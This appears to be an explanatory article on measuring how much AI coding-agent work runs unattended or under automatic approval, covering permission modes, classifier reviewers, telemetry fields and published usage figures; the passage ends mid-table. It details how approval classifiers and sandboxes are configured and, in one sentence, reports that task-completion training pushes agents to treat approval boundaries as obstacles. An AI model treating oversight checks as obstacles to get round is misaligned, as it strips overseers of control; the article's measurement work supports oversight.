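# Measuring how often AI agents run unattended or with automatic approval

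## What does it mean for an AI agent to run unattended?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages and use online services. The best-documented agents write software. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, and Cursor, a code editor with its own agent.

An AI agent runs unattended while no person is watching who could stop an action before it takes effect. This happens when a programmer gives the agent a task, turns off approval requests and goes to lunch, or when a schedule starts the agent at three in the morning with no one watching. It doesn't happen when a programmer reads each command before it runs. The unattended share is the fraction of an agent's use that is unattended, measured in sessions, tool calls or hours of work. These units can give different fractions for the same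 month of use, since a single overnight job may be one session in a hundred but take up half of the hours.

### A session, step by step

A session is one continuous conversation or job with an agent. A turn begins when the user sends a message and ends when the agent stops because it has finished or has a question. Within a turn, the model works in a loop. It requests the use of a tool, the program around the model carries out the request and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. Each action carried out this way is a tool call.

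Suppose a programmer types, "The login test fails. Find out why and fix it." The agent makes five tool calls in one turn: it reads the test file, reads the login code, runs the tests to see the error, changes one line and runs the tests again. It then ends the turn by reporting that the tests pass.

The permission mode, the setting that decides which tool calls need a person's approval, determines what the programmer sees while the agent works. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the two reads happen without a prompt, but an approval prompt appears before the test run. Anthropic's documentation shows an example prompt titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program that interprets typed commands), with the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and a question asking whether to proceed. The programmer can approve the command, approve it and skip future prompts for commands that begin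 with `npm test`, approve it and switch to a looser mode, or refuse. The agent waits until she answers. Refusing without a comment ends the turn, but if she adds one, the model receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues.

If she answers with a plain yes each time, she sees three prompts for the five tool calls, two for the test runs and one for the edit. If she chooses "don't ask again" for the tests, she sees only two, because that answer saves an allow rule, which lets every matching command run without a prompt. Claude Code writes the rule to a settings file in the project, and it applies to every later session there. If the tests run without a prompt next spring, she will have approved them, but months earlier and without knowing what they would contain by then.

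### Who decides, and who is watching

Automatic approval is any arrangement in which tool calls run without a person allowing each one. It is different from unattended work, though published figures often treat the two as the same. Settings determine who or what decides whether an action runs: a person, an allow rule, a classifier (here, a second model that reads a proposed action and allows or blocks it), or nobody. Whether anyone is watching depends on where the user is and what she is looking at, whatever the permission mode.

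| Arrangement | Who decides before an action runs? | Is anyone watching? |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step approval | A person, for most actions that change something | Yes, whenever someone answers a prompt |
| Automatic acceptance of file edits | Nobody for edits in the project; a person for most other commands | Often, though many users read the changes afterwards |
| Allow rules | A rule that a person saved earlier | Unknown |
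| Automatic approval inside a sandbox | Nobody inside the boundary; a person or a classifier at the boundary | Unknown |
| Auto mode | A classifier, for whatever the rules leave open | Unknown |
| Bypass mode | Nobody | Unknown |
| Cloud agents | Usually nobody, on a separate machine; sometimes a classifier | Usually not, though a user can look in |
| Scheduled jobs | Rules, a classifier or nobody, according to the job's settings | Rarely |
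| Scripted runs without a user interface | Rules, a classifier, another program or nobody | Rarely |

Settings fix the middle column. The right-hand column holds presumptions about typical use, and a careful estimate has to replace them with evidence.

### The permission modes

Step-by-step approval is the strictest arrangement in common use, but it still lets many actions run without asking the user. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. It doesn't ask before reading files inside the project or running a fixed set of read-only commands that list and search files. The tool calls in a Manual-mode session will therefore usually include some that were approved automatically. Codex has a similar policy called `untrusted`. Under OpenAI's definition, Codex asks before it runs any command outside a trusted set. Cursor has mostly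 dropped step-by-step approval and deprecated its "Ask Every Time" setting on May 22, 2026, according to the change history in its *Run Modes*. New users who want the old behaviour have to choose the Allowlist mode and leave the list empty.

A user who has to approve every step can't start a large task and walk away, because requests for approval keep arriving. Anthropic makes this point in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its launch announcement for a mode that requires fewer approvals. Every mode other than step-by-step approval removes some of those requests.

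Automatic acceptance of file edits (`acceptEdits` in Claude Code) removes the permission prompts for edits in the project folder and for common file commands there, such as copying, moving and deleting. Anthropic recommends it to people who would rather review changes afterwards than approve them one at a time. In plan mode, by contrast, the agent explores and writes a proposal, and ordinarily edits nothing until the user approves it. One of the approval options also moves the session into auto mode, so the user gives a single approval before all the work that follows.

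An allow rule can be as narrow as `npm test`, which covers one family of commands, or as broad as everything that begins with `python`, which covers nearly anything because a Python script can perform almost any operation. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, many users set up such blanket rules for convenience while working in manual approval. Any tally by mode counts their sessions as Manual, even though they may rarely see an approval prompt.

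A sandbox limits what a command can reach once it runs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers in Codex. The sandbox mode, which the operating system enforces, sets where commands can write and whether they can use the network. The approval policy sets when the agent has to stop and ask. For a folder under version control, OpenAI recommends a preset in which Codex has no network access and can edit files and run commands inside the folder without a person approving each action. Codex asks for approval when it needs to go beyond those limits.

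A user can also set the Codex approval policy to `never`, but the sandbox stays in force unless the user removes it as well. With a read-only sandbox and no prompts, Codex can read files and do little else. A count of "sessions without approval prompts" therefore groups this very confined setup with the most permissive one.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of a person. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then allows most reads and edits inside the project, and sends most of the remaining actions, chiefly shell commands and network requests, to the classifier. Edits in the project skip the check because the user can review them later through version control. By default, the classifier blocks force pushes (which overwrite shared history), production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, and the launch of another agent that would run without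 approval or a sandbox. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic's engineers removed so that they could not lead it to a bad decision.

When the classifier blocks an action, the model receives a reason and tries another approach. In an interactive session, approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, so a session in auto mode can still end up waiting for a person. The classifier sometimes allows actions it should block and blocks actions it should allow. Its error rate affects risk, but auto mode counts as automatic approval whatever that rate is.

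Codex and Cursor each have a counterpart called Auto-review. In Codex, the reviewer looks only at requests that would otherwise go to the user, such as a request to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer is itself a Codex agent, with the narrower job of deciding whether one such action should run. The company's alignment researchers say the jobs are separate because training for task completion creates pressure on the main agent to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. In Cursor, calls on the user's allowlist run at once, other shell commands run in a sandbox where they can, and a classifier reviews the rest. If the classifier blocks a call that the agent still judges sensible, Cursor prompts the user.

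Defaults have shifted towards these reviewers. Auto-review became Cursor's recommended default on May 29, 2026. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan. Somewhat earlier versions did so only on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and older ones started in Manual. Organisations with a configuration for American health-privacy law still start in Manual, and administrators can switch auto mode off. Codex, by contrast, sends approval requests to the user unless she chooses otherwise. The ChatGPT desktop app, which now also runs Codex, always offers "Ask for approval", but users have to enable "Auto-review" and "Full access" in the settings before either appears in the menu. These changes complicate comparisons over time, because a Claude Code user who worked without prompts in 2025 had to change the default, while one who does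 so now may just have kept it.

The shift has also made some of the research out of date. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. It found that 15 had approval at runtime, 16 let users set boundaries and 14 let them write policies, and concluded that no deployed system trusted a model alone to determine whether an action is safe. That conclusion doesn't fit auto mode well, because the classifier's approval is enough there to run a command that no rule covers. In May 2026, Cursor, one of the surveyed products, made such a classifier its recommended default. The counts still show that most products combine several mechanisms, so one session can contain decisions by a person, a rule and a model.

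Bypass mode turns off approval prompts without putting another check in their place. In Claude Code, the user starts it with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and Anthropic recommends it only in environments isolated from the rest of the machine, such as containers. Claude Code still applies rules that forbid a command or require a prompt, and it still checks commands that would delete the home directory or the root of the file system. From version 2.1.311, users can turn off that last check by setting a variable. Cursor's equivalent is Run Everything, and Codex's is the flag `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short.

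"YOLO mode" is the community's loosely defined nickname for running an agent with every action approved automatically. Docker, which sells container software, lists GitHub Copilot's command-line switch `--allow-all`, and its alias `--yolo`, in its guide *YOLO Mode*. The guide also includes Codex's older `--full-auto` switch, although OpenAI treats that switch as a deprecated form of a command that keeps the sandbox. People answering a survey question about "YOLO mode" could therefore include sandboxed runs or leave them out.

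### Runs with nobody at the keyboard

A background run is agent work that a person, a schedule or another program starts and then leaves to proceed alone. Cloud agents are the most visible kind. Cursor gives each one a dedicated machine and never asks the user to approve its actions there. Codex cloud uses containers that OpenAI manages, which have network access during setup. Before the agent starts, the system removes any stored passwords and keys and, by default, cuts off network access. Isolation provides the protection that approval prompts provide on a laptop. Claude Code's cloud sessions ignore any setting in a project's files that would bypass approval prompts, so that a project cannot turn them off for whoever opens it.

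Scripted runs have no user interface. A programmer puts `claude -p` or `codex exec` in a script with a task, and the agent works through the task and exits. From version 2.1.302, scripted Claude Code runs start in Manual mode, the strictest mode, unless the script names another. Because nobody is there to answer approval requests, Claude Code denies every call that would need approval unless an allow rule covers the call or another program answers in the person's place. Anthropic notes that such a program may not see every call, since in auto and bypass modes Claude Code can approve a call before the request reaches the program. If a log records only the mode, a scripted run in Manual would look closely supervised even though nobody is watching it.

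Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes two setups at opposite ends of the range of unattended runs. For automated checks on new code, the script lists the tools it will need, such as `npm test` and file reading, and a mode called `dontAsk` refuses any other call that would bring up a prompt. To "run fully unattended inside a container", the script combines `claude -p` with the bypass flag. Nobody watches either run, but in the `dontAsk` run a person has decided in advance what the agent may do, while in the bypass run the container is almost the only limit on what the agent does.

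A scheduled job is a scripted run or a cloud session that starts automatically at set times. Its settings determine its permission mode, and it may run every night for months after anyone last checked them. Users can also move a session on their own machine to the background. Claude Code allows bypass mode there only after they have accepted its warning about the mode, normally in an earlier interactive session.

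### Where the two questions come apart

A programmer trying bypass mode for the first time might run the agent in a container, read each command as it appears, and be ready to interrupt. Any count of permission modes would group her session with overnight jobs, because nobody approves the agent's actions in either case. But she can stop a ten-minute data transfer in its second minute or halt a misguided plan before its next step, though she can't stop a deletion that takes a few milliseconds. If a session is attended when a person could stop an action before it takes effect, hers is attended for slow or foreseeable harms and unattended for fast ones.

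Suppose a colleague is working in Manual mode during an hour-long session. He doesn't notice that the agent has asked to run the tests, and he leaves the room for fifty minutes. The agent makes no tool calls while it waits for approval, so it can do no damage, but a crude measure based on how long the session is open would still record fifty unattended minutes. It is therefore better to count agent-hours. An agent-hour is one hour of work by one agent, so three agents that work for an hour make three agent-hours, and the fifty minutes of waiting add nothing to the total.

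The colleague's safety depends on the prompt waiting indefinitely, as most prompts do. But in auto and bypass modes, Claude Code's terminal prompt for deleting a critical directory expires after two minutes. If nobody answers, the program refuses the deletion and sends the model alternative instructions so that an unattended session can keep working. After three such prompts expire, it refuses these deletions immediately without showing a prompt. The work the agent does after an unanswered prompt is fully unattended, even though the deletion was blocked.

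### Time at risk

Risk analysts want to know what share of agent work is unattended because many accidents with agents can happen only when nobody could step in. In a kitchen, for example, a pan can catch fire unnoticed only while the burner is on and the cook is out of the room. If a household cooks for 400 hours a year and the cook is elsewhere for 40 of them, the time at risk, meaning the part of total operating time during which a given accident could happen, is 40 hours. An estimate that used all 400 would be ten times too high. For burns from spitting fat, the time at risk is the time when the cook stands at the stove. Usage reports for agents give total sessions or hours, which an analyst can multiply by the unattended share to estimate the time at risk. The result can then be used in a calculation such as layer of protection analysis, a method from the chemical and process industries.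 The estimate is less accurate the more the unattended hours differ from the hours when the accident could happen. An agent that works all night in a container without network access adds eight hours to the unattended total, but next to nothing to the time at risk for a leak of private data over the internet.

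## How is the unattended share calculated from an agent's logs?

To calculate the unattended share, an analyst collects the events that the agent's software records and joins them into turns and sessions. She then labels each stretch of running time by who approved the work and whether a person was present, adds up the time under each label, and divides by a total. The hard part is choosing the labels and the total, since different choices can give 30% or 74% for the same month of logs without anyone making a mistake.

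### From events to running time

Claude Code and Codex can both export events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending records of a program's activity to a monitoring database. Each event is a timestamped line with a few fields. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, the reference for Claude Code's exports, describes many events, including submitted prompts, permission decisions, finished tool calls and changes of permission mode.

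Suppose a programmer opens a session at 9:00 and closes it at 9:50. The events divide those fifty minutes as follows.

| Time | What happens | Is the agent running? | Who approves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:02 | In Manual mode, the agent reads files | Yes | A built-in rule |
| 9:02–9:05 | A prompt to run the tests waits for an answer | No | |
| 9:05–9:06 | The tests run | Yes | The programmer |
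| 9:06–9:26 | She switches to auto mode, and the agent edits and tests | Yes | Rules and a classifier |
| 9:26–9:50 | The turn is over and the session sits open | No | |

The agent ran for 23 minutes and spent 20 of them in auto mode, which is 87% of its running time. Labelling the whole session by its starting mode would give 0%, and dividing the 20 minutes by the 50 minutes that the session was open would give 40%.

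To build such a table, the analyst needs identifiers that link the events. In Claude Code, `session.id` links an event to its session, and `prompt.id` links it to the prompt that triggered it, so all events with the same `prompt.id` belong to the same turn. She should sort the events by timestamp, because Claude Code's own event numbering restarts when a user resumes an old session.

The number of sessions depends partly on the user's habits. The `/clear` command empties the conversation and assigns a new `session.id`, so a programmer who clears after every task produces more sessions than a colleague who does the same work in one long conversation. Claude Code's counter of session starts also goes up when a user resumes a session or just opens the dashboard that lists her agents. Counting distinct `session.id` values instead of using this counter avoids those extra counts.

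### Did a person or a setting allow the call?

Two guides on Daniel Vaughan's Codex blog cover the events that Codex exports. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an event that records the approval policy and sandbox mode once, at the start of each session. *Codex CLI Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that all of a session's events share a conversation identifier. The table below compares these fields with Claude Code's. A dash marks an item missing from the log events and common fields that Vaughan lists.

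| What the analyst needs | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Session | `session.id` | `conversation.id` |
| User | `user.id` or an account identifier | – |
| How the session started | `app.entrypoint` (off by default) | – |
| Starting permission mode | Not among the fields on every event | `codex.conversation_starts` |
| Change of mode | `permission_mode_changed` | – |
| Who or what allowed a call | `source` on `tool_decision` | `source` on `codex.tool_decision` |
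| Time a tool ran | `duration_ms` on `tool_result` | Duration on `codex.tool_result` |
| Time a prompt waited | `claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user` | – |
| Which of several agents acted | `agent_id`, `parent_agent_id` | – |

The `source` field is the best indication of whether a person or a setting allowed a call. In an interactive Claude Code session, `user_temporary` means the user answered "Yes" at a prompt or, for a file, gave access for the rest of the session. `user_permanent` means the user chose "don't ask again", which saved an allow rule. `hook` means a script installed by the user or their organisation made the decision. `user_reject` means the user refused the call, and `user_abort` means they dismissed the prompt.

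Claude Code records every other decision as `config`, whether an allow rule matched, the permission mode let the call through, company policy decided, the user had granted access earlier in the session, or the tool is harmless by nature, such as one that reads a file. The event doesn't indicate which of these applied, so a session in bypass mode and a session in Manual mode that only reads files can produce the same run of `config` decisions.

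The permission mode would separate them, but Claude Code logs a mode event only when the mode changes. If the mode changed during a session, the analyst can read the starting mode from the `from_mode` field of the first mode event. If a user starts in bypass mode and stays there, the log has no mode event, so organisations that want to identify these sessions have to record the launch settings themselves.

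Anthropic has closed this gap in Cowork, a second agent that works through the Claude desktop app. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Cowork record the permission mode for every tool decision. When the classifier made the decision, they also record its verdict: allow, block, no usable verdict, or unavailable. The `source` is still `config` for all four. The Cowork page refers readers to Claude Code's documentation for the meaning of these values, so newer versions of Claude Code probably export them too.

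The `source` field is more misleading in scripted runs. In an interactive session, Claude Code writes `user_permanent` once, when the user saves a rule, and `config` for every later call that the rule allows. In runs started with `claude -p` or through Anthropic's software kit for building agents, it writes `user_permanent` for the later calls as well. A nightly job that runs the tests forty times under a rule saved months earlier can thus log forty decisions with a source beginning in `user`, although nobody was present. An analyst has to separate scripted from interactive sessions before reading `source`. The `app.entrypoint` field records how a session started, but administrators have to switch it on.

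An analyst should also take decisions from the `tool_result` event, which repeats the source of the decision for every call that ran. One user reported that version 2.1.42 exported results but no decision events from scripted runs. A count based only on decision events would have missed those runs, which are the least likely to have someone watching.

Codex has a simpler field, `source`, which at first was either `user` or `config`. Since a code change in March 2026, Codex writes `automated_reviewer` when its reviewing agent, rather than the user, approved the request. This field and the policy recorded at the start are enough to label most calls by approver.

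Where a log has no approval field, some analysts use duration instead. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* explicitly leaves autonomy undefined and sorts agents by whether a turn lasts longer than a set threshold. This method works on almost any log, but it counts a thirty-minute turn that someone watched from start to finish as autonomous and leaves out a two-minute job that a schedule started at night.

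### Choosing the denominator

The agent-hour share is the easiest to define exactly. Divide each agent's running time into intervals. Let *d*ᵢ be the length of interval *i*, and let *u*ᵢ be 1 if the interval was unattended and 0 if it wasn't. Then

agent-hour share = Σ *u*ᵢ*d*ᵢ ÷ Σ *d*ᵢ

where Σ means the sum over all intervals of all agents. The shares by session, user and tool call count things instead of adding up time. The same formulas give the share of automatic approval if *u*ᵢ marks approval instead of presence, and approval is what most logs can supply.

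Counting sessions and counting agent-minutes can give very different results. In a hypothetical month, a company's agents run 700 manual sessions of 10 minutes, 250 automatic-approval sessions of 30 minutes and 50 background runs of 4 hours. These take 7,000, 7,500 and 12,000 agent-minutes respectively, or 26,500 in total. Sessions without manual approval make up 300 of the 1,000 sessions (30%) but 19,500 of the 26,500 agent-minutes (74%).

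The example needs more detail to cover the other two denominators. Suppose 100 people ran seven manual sessions each. Fifty of them also ran five automatic-approval sessions each, and five of those fifty also started ten background runs each. All agents make two tool calls a minute, and in manual sessions a person answers a prompt for one in four calls.

| Denominator | Formula | Without manual approval | Background runs only |
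|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Users with at least one such session ÷ all users | 50% | 5% |
| Sessions | Such sessions ÷ all sessions | 30% | 5% |
| Agent-hours | Hours in such sessions ÷ all agent-hours | 74% | 45% |
| Tool calls | Calls that no person allowed, or calls in background runs ÷ all calls | 93% | 45% |

The 93% is high because three quarters of the calls in manual sessions also ran without a prompt. This is realistic, since Anthropic's engineers say that standing rules allow most actions in Claude Code. An analyst who cares about consequential actions can exclude calls that change nothing from both the numerator and the denominator. If one call in four needs permission in every kind of session, the share then falls back to 74%.

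A second version of the user share is the average of each person's own share of agent-hours. Here the average is 36%, because the half of the staff who never left Manual mode lower it.

The right denominator depends on the purpose. A manager who wants to know how many people need training on sandboxes should count users. Someone studying habits can count sessions, as long as she explains how she counts mixed ones, like the session that began at 9:00. One workable rule is to count the fraction of each session's running time that qualifies. The agent-hour is the natural unit for accidents that become more likely the longer an agent works, and the tool call is the natural unit for accidents that arise from single actions. A session share is a poor substitute for either, and at this company it would understate the hours without manual approval by more than half.

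The table's percentages put the unattended share of agent-hours between 45% and 74%, assuming that people stayed at their desks in manual sessions and nobody looked in on the background runs. The share is 45% if someone watched every minute of the automatic-approval sessions and 74% if nobody watched them. Approval logs alone can't narrow this range.

### Errors that shift the result

Users switch modes in the middle of a session, often right after they approve a plan, so the analyst should split the session at each change, as in the table of the 9:00 session. Claude Code's `permission_mode_changed` event gives the time, the old mode and the new one. `config` can still mean something different before and after the split, because Claude Code drops the broadest allow rules when a session enters auto mode, and commands that those rules used to allow may go to the classifier. Vaughan lists no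 mode-change event for Codex, so the analyst has to infer the switch from the decisions, for example from the point where the user stops approving actions, and mark the period around it as uncertain.

Counting waiting time as running time can push the share up or down. If each manual session at the invented company also included five minutes of waiting on unanswered prompts, and the analyst counted those minutes, the manual total would rise to 10,500 minutes and the share without manual approval would fall from 74% to 65%. An automatic-approval session that stalls on a single prompt at 6 p.m. raises the share, because it adds a night of idle hours to the automatic total.

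Claude Code's optional traces, a more detailed export that times each operation, make the correction possible. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, an earlier edition of the same reference, the record for each tool call separates time spent waiting for permission from time spent running. The call's overall duration includes both, so the analyst should add up only the running times and the model's response times. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle to public data. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs, and measured agent runtime excluding time spent waiting for user input.

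Parallel work is harder to see in the logs. An agent can hand parts of a task to subagents, which are other agents that it starts and that report back to it. Baumann and colleagues found that this happened at least once in 48% of the Claude Code sessions in their data. If every background run in the invented example had kept three agents busy instead of one, the share of agent-minutes without manual approval would be 86%.

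The analyst can fix this by keeping a separate timeline for each `agent_id` and adding up the timelines. Claude Code leaves that field empty for the main agent, so she has to label that agent herself. She also has to avoid counting the same minutes twice, because in the traces a subagent's work sits inside the parent's tool call, which lasts as long as the subagent does. When that call is the parent's only activity, the parent is waiting, so she leaves that time out of the parent's timeline.

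Some runs are still going when the data end, so the analyst knows only that they lasted at least until then. Statisticians call this censoring. It distorts the unattended share most when a log records a run's duration only after the run finishes, because unfinished runs are then missing from the total, and long runs are the most likely to be unfinished. If the invented company lost ten of its fifty background runs this way, the background share of agent-minutes would drop from 45% to 40%.

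Each tool call has its own timestamp, so the analyst can use the calls to rebuild unfinished runs, then count only the part of each run that falls within the month. That is enough to calculate the share of agent-hours. To estimate the typical length of a run, she needs a method from survival analysis, such as the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. This method includes each unfinished run for as long as it was observed. If a laptop crashes and the log has no end time for a session, it is sensible to treat the session's last event as its end.

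Other runs never reach the log. Claude Code exports nothing until someone turns the export on, and settings installed on employees' computers don't apply to cloud sessions. Administrators have to configure those separately, either through settings that Claude Code fetches from a server or in the cloud environment itself, and the environment's network rules have to allow the exported data through. If a company forgets to do this, the runs missing from its log will mainly be background runs. If all fifty background runs in the example were unlogged cloud sessions, the measured share of agent-minutes with automatic approval would be 52% instead of 74%. Comparing the number of logged sessions with the vendor's own usage statistics will usually reveal a gap that large.

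Researchers can also remove unattended work on purpose. Baumann and colleagues filtered out data that appeared to come from automated bots, which suits a study of how people and agents interact. But at least some of those records belong in the numerator of an unattended share, so an analyst calculating one should keep them under a separate label. The study's sample also doesn't represent all users, because it covers early adopters who chose to publish their logs. Correcting for that requires weighting or a better sample.

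A few heavy users can dominate a total. At the invented company, five of the hundred people account for almost half of all agent-minutes, so the result would have been quite different if one of them had been on holiday. The confidence interval should reflect that uncertainty. The usual formulas don't, because they treat every session as an independent observation, even though ten overnight runs by one enthusiast are closer to one observation than to ten.

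An analyst can calculate a confidence interval for the share by resampling users, a form of bootstrap. She draws 100 users at random from the 100 in the data, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. She keeps every session of each user drawn, recalculates the share, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The background share of agent-minutes was 45%, and this method gives it an interval of roughly 15% to 61%. Resampling by session would give 38% to 52%, which is too narrow. Even the wider interval is rough because the data include only five heavy users, so it helps to publish the share of hours that belongs to the top few.

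Resampling by user requires knowing which records belong to which user. Claude Code's `user.id` is a random number stored on one computer, so a person with a laptop and a desktop counts as two people. An account identifier is better, but it can't distinguish users when an agent works under a shared identity, as Claude does when employees use it in a team's Slack channel.

When companies build their own agents on Anthropic's models and send requests through its API, Anthropic can't reliably group those requests into sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) therefore uses the single tool call as its unit, with a sample of 998,481 calls. The resulting share of tool calls can't be converted into a share of sessions or hours.

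Anthropic points out that this kind of sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. In the invented example, background runs are 5% of sessions but would make up 45% of a random sample of tool calls. The analyst can limit the imbalance by capping how many calls any one customer contributes, and should state the denominator either way. The lasting remedy is to attach an identifier to each request, which Claude Code already allows in scripted runs. If a nightly program starts twenty of these runs and passes each the same trace identifier, the analyst can group the twenty sessions as one job.

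Those requests have no approval field, so Anthropic had Claude read the context of each call and judge whether a human was involved. When Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. This can happen when the context includes a person's message only because the agent is moderating or analysing it. The estimated share of calls with human involvement is therefore an upper bound, and at least the remaining share had no human involved.

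### Was anyone there?

Approval is easy to log because the program shows the prompt and receives any answer. A person's presence is harder to log, since the program can detect it only when the person interacts with it.

A logged prompt doesn't always mean that a person was present. Claude Code logs its `user_prompt` event when a user submits a prompt, but also on turns that it starts on its own. An interruption in the middle of a turn is much better evidence, since someone must have been following the work to cut it short. The lack of an interruption is only weak evidence that nobody was watching, because a satisfied user has no reason to step in.

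The last keystroke is the most practical substitute. Claude Code already exports a counter of active time that separates the user's keyboard interaction from the agent's running tools and responses. By default it sends its metrics every minute, so an analyst can line up typing and agent work fairly closely. She must then decide how long a keystroke counts as evidence that the user is present. In the 9:00 session, the programmer last touched the keyboard at 9:06 and the agent worked until 9:26. If a keystroke counts for five minutes, 15 of the 23 running minutes were unattended, or 65%. If it counts for fifteen minutes, 5 were unattended, or 22%. Since no single length is correct, an analyst should report the share for several.

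Window focus gives a little more evidence of whether a user is watching the agent. An editor or operating system can record which window is in front, and a user who has spent twenty minutes in her email is probably not reading the agent's output. But she may have the agent on a second screen, and a terminal stays in front when the user leaves for lunch.

Response time to approval prompts is better evidence of whether the person is present. A reply within eight seconds shows that the person was at the machine, while a reply after fifty minutes suggests she was away, or at least not looking, for much of that time. Claude Code's traces contain this delay for every prompt. But prompts are common in manual sessions, where there is little doubt that the person is present, and rare in automatic ones. The few prompts in auto mode follow blocked or drastic actions, so they aren't a random sample of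 the session. A quick reply also doesn't prove that the person read the request.

All of these signals raise privacy concerns, which differ from those raised by logging content. By default, Claude Code's export hides the text of prompts and the details of commands, but it attaches the user's email address whenever one is available. Cowork always attaches the address for users signed in with an Anthropic account, and Anthropic advises administrators who object to filter it out after the data arrive. If keystroke times or window focus are also logged, the employer has a minute-by-minute record of when each named employee was at their desk, whatever the purpose of the measurement. Employees who know this may start pressing keys just to appear present, which would also distort the measurement.

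Software on the user's machine could do the labelling instead and send only two numbers a week, the agent-hours with and without a recent sign of a person, so the raw times would never leave the computer. The analyst would still need a stable pseudonym for each user in order to resample by user, and a pseudonym gives little anonymity in a team of six.

An easier compromise is to collect detailed signals from a small group of volunteers and apply the result to everyone else. Let *q* be the fraction of automatic-approval time during which the volunteers were away. The unattended share of agent-hours at the invented company is then (12,000 + *q* × 7,500) ÷ 26,500, which is 57% if *q* is 40%. Volunteers who know that someone is timing their absences may well stay closer to the screen than their colleagues, in which case the true share is higher.

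## What share of agent sessions run with automatic approval?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. The full share of sessions with automatic approval was higher, because the 25% excludes sessions in auto mode, which also run without a person approving each action. A week after the post, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers, so the share has almost certainly risen a lot since.

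The table lists the main published figures. The first three come from the August post, and the last comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of its public API.

| Figure | What it counts | Denominator | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Sessions that start in bypass mode | Interactive Claude Code sessions | Published August 2026 |
| 62% | People who have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Claude Code users | Published August 2026 |
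| 49.5% | People who have written an allow rule for shell commands | Active command-line users of Claude Code | June 2026 |
| 73% | Tool calls that appear to have a human in the loop | 998,481 tool calls on the public API | Late 2025 to early 2026 |

The August post also reports that users accept 97% of approval prompts. That figure covers only actions that a person was asked to approve, so it does not measure automatic approval.

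### How 25%, 62% and 49.5% fit together

The 25% figure counts sessions, while the other two count people who have done something at least once. Suppose 100 people run ten sessions each in a month. Twenty of them always start in bypass mode and ten do so half the time, which makes 250 of the 1,000 sessions, or 25%. Another 32 have never used bypass mode but clicked "don't ask again" once, for a test command last spring. The second row of the table would count all 62 of these people, although more than half of them only clicked once.

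Far fewer people could also account for the 25%. Suppose 10 out of 100 people always used bypass mode and ran 30 sessions a month each, while the other 90 never used it and ran 10 each. Bypass mode would still account for 25% of sessions.

The 62% and 49.5% groups overlap by an unknown amount. If both figures described the same population, at least 11.5% of users would be in both groups, since the figures add up to 111.5%. Between zero and 38% of users would have done none of these things. The 62% also includes both someone who once auto-approved `npm test` and someone who has not seen an approval prompt for months, so it is a poor measure of how much work runs without approval.

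The allow rules are more informative, because Anthropic describes their contents. It reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters, such as `Bash(python:*)` or `Bash(node:*)`, which it considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command in practice. If these are shares of all active command-line users, 48% of users have a broad rule and a surprisingly small 1.5% have written only narrow ones. If they are shares of the people who have written rules, about 24% of users have a broad one. The wording favours the first reading, but analysts who rely on the number should try both.

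A broad rule matters most in Manual mode and in the mode that accepts file edits automatically. It has no effect in bypass mode, where the calls run anyway, and Claude Code ignores it in auto mode. A rough estimate of how many sessions it could affect assumes that people with broad rules run as many sessions as everyone else, start in bypass mode equally often, and have their rules in force in every project. On those assumptions, 48% of the sessions outside bypass mode, or 36% of all sessions, have a broad rule, and 39% of all sessions have neither bypass mode nor a broad rule. If the lower reading of 24% replaces the 48%, these shares of all sessions become 18% and 57%.

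The assumptions are all doubtful. People who dislike prompts probably both write broad rules and use bypass mode, so fewer of the remaining sessions would have a broad rule. Some of those sessions were also in auto mode, where the rule doesn't apply. Still, the calculation shows why the 25% figure doesn't mean that a person approved the actions in the other 75%.

The share of users with an allow rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every 5 weeks. At that rate it would reach 100% about a year after June 2026, so growth has to slow eventually. The default change in August may have slowed it already, since users who rarely see a prompt have little reason to write a rule that prevents one. But the share is slow to fall, because a rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it, and a user who switched permanently to auto mode could still count among the 49.5%.

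### Where a session starts and where it spends its time

A session can enter or leave bypass mode after it starts. Anthropic documents a launch option, `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions`, that makes bypass mode available without turning it on. The user can then switch to it with a keyboard shortcut. If she starts in plan mode instead, the prompt for approving the plan offers to switch the whole session to bypass mode. Even before she approves anything, the shell commands the agent runs while planning skip both the classifier and the usual prompts. A count by starting mode would still record this as a plan mode session.

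Switching modes also creates false positives. When both optional modes are available, the keyboard shortcut passes through bypass mode on the way to auto mode, so counting every session that was ever in bypass mode would include sessions that spent only half a second there. Adding up the time in each mode avoids both errors.

Session length matters at least as much. Let *s* be the share of sessions that start in bypass mode, and let *r* be the average running time of those sessions divided by the average running time of the others. If nobody switches modes, then

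share of agent-hours in bypass mode = *sr* ÷ (*sr* + 1 − *s*)

With *s* at 25%, the result depends heavily on *r*.

| Bypass sessions run | Share of agent-hours in bypass mode |
|---|---|
| Half as long as the others | 14% |
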